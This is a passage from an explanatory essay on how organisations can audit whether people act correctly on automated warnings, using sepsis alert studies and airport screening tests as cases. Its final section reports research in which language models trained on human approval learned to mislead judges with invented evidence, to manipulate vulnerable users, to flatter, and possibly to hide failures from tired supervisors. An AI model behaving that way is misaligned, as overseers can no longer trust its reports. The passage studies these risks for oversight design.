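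Johns Hopkins built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in which clinicians open an alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. Its logs therefore show whether clinicians agreed with an alert as well as whether they opened it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

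The Johns Hopkins researchers also checked which of these patients had sepsis. Clinicians had confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients with sepsis and, based on the published counts, about 25% of those for patients without it, so their selectivity was about 46 points. They did distinguish true alerts from false ones, but they also rejected more than a quarter of the true alerts they evaluated. Some patients in the 25% may have had sepsis that the researchers' definition missed.

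Whether a clinician evaluated an alert promptly depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Emergency department staff were about 22% more likely to do so, and clinicians who had recently used TREWS were also more likely to. A large number of alerts in the previous 24 hours made prompt evaluation less likely. Experience with TREWS may have made clinicians more willing to use it, or the most enthusiastic users may have kept using it.

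Clinicians were more likely to reject a true alert when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis, was younger, or was severely ill in other ways, and also on evening and night shifts. Alerts have the most to offer when patients lack the usual symptoms, since clinicians may well spot a textbook case unaided. Clinicians can respond well to true alerts on average but poorly to alerts for these patients, so auditors should report the unusual cases separately.

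### Why prompt answers look better than they are

Patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours than when they rejected the alert or left it unread. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) summarises a larger study that monitored 590,736 patients and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

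Answering alerts promptly may not save that many lives, because clinicians weren't answering at random, and the patients whose alerts they answered promptly may have had better prospects anyway.

Suppose 200 patients have sepsis. Half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Suppose also that a prompt response doesn't change any patient's risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the typical cases and 40 of the confusing ones.

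| | Prompt answer | No prompt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
| Confusing cases | 40 patients, 8 deaths | 60 patients, 12 deaths |
| Total | 120 patients, 16 deaths (13.3%) | 80 patients, 14 deaths (17.5%) |

Patients whose warnings were answered promptly die less often, by 4.2 percentage points, even though the answers had no effect. Comparing typical cases only with each other removes the gap, and statistical adjustment tries to make this kind of comparison. But it can adjust only for differences in the record, which may not include a nurse's hunch that a patient "looks wrong".

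The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, prompt responses will seem harmful.

The antibiotic result has a further weakness. Clinicians who confirm an alert have decided that the patient has sepsis, so they will order antibiotics. Part of the 1.85-hour difference therefore comes from comparing clinicians who thought the patient had sepsis with clinicians who didn't, rather than from the alert itself.

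### Comparing visible alerts with hidden ones

A fairer test compares everyone whose supervisors could see the warnings with everyone whose supervisors could not, whether or not anybody responded. SCREEN, a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, made this comparison. According to the trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert software ran on every ward, but staff could not see the alerts at first. The researchers made them visible on five more wards at a time, usually every two months, in random order.

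The alert was a simple rule, not AI. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients had died in hospital when alerts were visible, compared with 3.1% when they were hidden. After adjustment for the ward and the time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment is reasonable because visible alerts came later in the trial, when more patients had COVID-19. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the statistical model being right.

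Wards with visible alerts also had more emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped (1.0% versus 0.6%) and slightly more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can make more likely. An audit that measured only prompt treatment would have missed both increases.

The hidden alerts also show what would have happened without a warning. On wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who set them off. Only 14% of those patients had a blood test for lactate, a common check in suspected sepsis, within 12 hours. On wards with hidden alerts, 10% had the test. Showing the alerts therefore increased testing by about four percentage points, a much smaller effect than a dashboard of acknowledgements would suggest.

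Randomised trials of alerts in emergency departments have mostly measured speed. The 2026 review describes one with 598 sepsis patients in which an alert that also went to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46, as staff there were already quick and the alert had little to improve.

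The pharmacist in the first trial may have mattered as much as the software. The alert reached someone who could help get the drug to the patient, and we can't tell from this trial how much of the effect came from the pharmacist and how much from the flag on the screen.

Reports from hospitals that switched on an AI alert for everyone are encouraging but harder to interpret. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports that the use of COMPOSER, a system at UC San Diego, was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths among more than 6,200 sepsis patients. Any other improvement in the same months could also have contributed.

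*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes an alert for general deterioration that automatically calls the hospital's rapid response team. The hospital had fewer deaths and more calls to the team. Because the software makes the call, no nurse has to believe the alert first. If the benefit is real, some of it may come from removing the nurse's decision about whether to call, which other hospitals try to improve. The team then has to respond to the false alarms.

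*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies of various designs and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. Pooling seven randomised trials with 3,409 patients gives a similar estimate, but the interval runs from a 40% reduction in the odds of death to an 18% increase. The evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment is stronger than the evidence that they save lives. Many studies don't examine what happens in practice. Only three of the 11 in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) looked beyond the detector's accuracy.

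### Finding out whether dismissed warnings were true

To calculate how often supervisors act on true warnings, an auditor has to know how many of the dismissed warnings were true. Hospitals usually check this in the patient's later record, which takes little effort but can give a badly wrong count.

Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. As they acknowledge, their data therefore can't include cases that nobody treated. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and never treats the patient for sepsis, the record will show no sepsis and the dismissal will look correct.

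The error can also go the other way. Clinicians who act on a false alert may take a culture and start antibiotics, which are two of the criteria in the definition. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the false alert will then be counted as a true one.

On ward B, staff dismissed 12 true alerts. Suppose seven of those patients got worse and were treated later, while nobody treated the other five. Suppose also that five of the 32 false alerts that staff acted on were recorded as sepsis.

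| | What happened on ward B | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 8 of 20 (40%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| False alerts acted on | 32 of 80 (40%) | 27 of 80 (34%) |
| Selectivity | 0 points | 31 points |

Staff who were guessing now appear to have fair judgement. The total number of true alerts hasn't changed, so an auditor would find nothing suspicious in the records.

The remedy is to check whether warnings were right without relying on the first supervisor's decision. A hospital could choose some dismissed alerts at random and have a second clinician examine those patients the same day, without telling that clinician what the first one decided. For an AI agent, somebody could read the full log or ask the database's owner whether the deletion was legitimate. Accepted warnings need the same check, or the two groups will be judged by different standards of proof.

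A small sample can easily contain no true warnings, as with the discarded flags about AI agents. Only two of ward A's 60 dismissed alerts were true, and a random sample of 15 would include neither about 56% of the time. A ward that dismisses few true alerts has to combine several months of samples, or check every dismissal for a while.

Before reviewers learn how the case ended, they should also judge whether the dismissal was reasonable given the evidence the supervisor had.

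### Inserting known cases

Follow-up takes a long time when real problems are rare. An airport screener may work for years without seeing a bomb, so nobody can calculate the screener's detection rate from real bombs. Airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener marks the item, the software reveals that it was a test and removes it so the screener can check the actual bag. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss.

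The airport knows exactly how many threats it inserted, so it can calculate the share that screeners catch, which it could not do otherwise. Screeners also get practice and immediate feedback, which the real work almost never provides.

The same idea applies to AI-raised warnings, but supervisors react to a message rather than searching every bag as screeners do. The test therefore has to include the message and the evidence behind it. An organisation could insert some warnings with a log that proves misconduct and others with a log that proves the agent innocent. It needs both kinds because a supervisor who acts on every warning would get full marks on a test that included only the first.

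Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee AI agents. The organisation would plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work, and a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use it for performance reviews, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. None of this comes from an experiment with AI warnings.

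Adding test cases can also change the performance they are meant to measure. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Suppose a team receives 1,000 warnings a month, ten of them true, and its manager adds 40 true test cases. The share of true warnings rises from 1% to nearly 5%, which may make the team more alert. If it does, the team's score will overstate how well it did before the tests began. The extra alertness is a benefit if the tests are permanent, but it may fade if they stop.

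Test cases can only resemble problems that somebody has already imagined. A reviewer may learn to recognise the planted cases, particularly if the organisation reuses a small set, and then catch all of them while missing a new kind of misconduct. Reviewing 40 test cases a month also takes more than five hours, at eight minutes each.

They also tend to test one person at one screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result is not an X-ray detection rate. But it suggests that an organisation should sometimes follow a test warning from the monitor to the person who can stop the harm. At Kenwood High School, a test that ended when the safety office cancelled the alert would have counted as a complete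 success, because it would have missed what happened afterwards.

When acting on a planted warning could cause harm, such as by giving a real patient antibiotics or sending armed officers to a school, the organisation has to reveal the test before the action starts. A hospital can test the later steps with simulated patients or old records, although staff who know that a patient isn't real may behave differently.

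### When the AI learns from approval

An organisation that measures acceptance may want to train the AI on it, since each supervisor's decision seems to provide a ready-made label. The AI would then learn which warnings supervisors accept rather than which are correct.

Suppose an AI gains one point when a supervisor accepts a warning, loses one when the supervisor dismisses it, and gets nothing for staying silent. It does best by warning only when the chance of acceptance is above 50%. Suppose also that a manager accepts 80% of warnings about other people's projects but only 30% of warnings about the manager's own. A warning about the manager's own project then earns the AI −0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), even if the AI is 90% sure there is a problem, so training will teach it to keep quiet about those projects. A weak warning about someone else's project will earn it as much as a strong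 one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear measurements of the persuasive half of this problem. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and they judged answers the model gave both before and after this training. The answers were either short computer programs or responses to questions about a long passage.

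Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to the reading questions and 18 points more likely to accept a faulty program. Nobody had asked the models to mislead, but they learned to support wrong answers to the reading questions with selected or invented evidence, and their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people tried. The models were small by today's standards, and the judges were short of time, as supervisors often are.

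In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An auditor who sampled conversations at random could easily have missed the manipulation. If the same happened with warnings, an AI might be honest with careful supervisors but write to persuade those who never open the log.

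In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had correctly warned before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it.

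Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents that work for hours under a tiring supervisor. A tired supervisor may accept a doubtful plan that an alert one would refuse, as long as the reason given is fluent. If developers count approvals from either as success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor even less careful. A model could also learn which failures people rarely inspect. The paper argues for this loop but doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed system, though it cites evidence for parts of it. People prefer and trust overly agreeable models, and Claude users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

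A product team that tries ten wordings of a warning and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate is selecting for persuasion, even if it never trains a model on the results. It should test each wording on warnings known to be true and warnings known to be false, then keep the one that most raises the acceptance rate for true warnings above the rate for false ones.

Mitchell and colleagues would use approval in training only if developers check it against independent measures of how good the oversight was. A developer can go further and score the AI on what turned out to be true. If the AI states a probability *p* that the problem is real, its penalty can be

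(*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the problem was real and 0 if it wasn't. An AI that believes the probability is 40% expects a penalty of 0.24 if it states 40%, and 0.49 if it states 90% to get attention. Staying silent, if the developer scores that as 0%, costs 0.40. Honesty is the best policy under this rule, and the supervisor's opinion of the warning doesn't enter into it.

The rule depends on the quality of *y*. If *y* comes from a record that the supervisor's own decision shaped, as happened with the sepsis records on ward B, the AI again learns what supervisors accept. Developers also have to score silence, so they need to include cases where the AI said nothing and somebody later checked. Planted cases and re-examined dismissals can provide some of the labels for *y*, but the AI shouldn't train on the cases that the organisation uses to test it.
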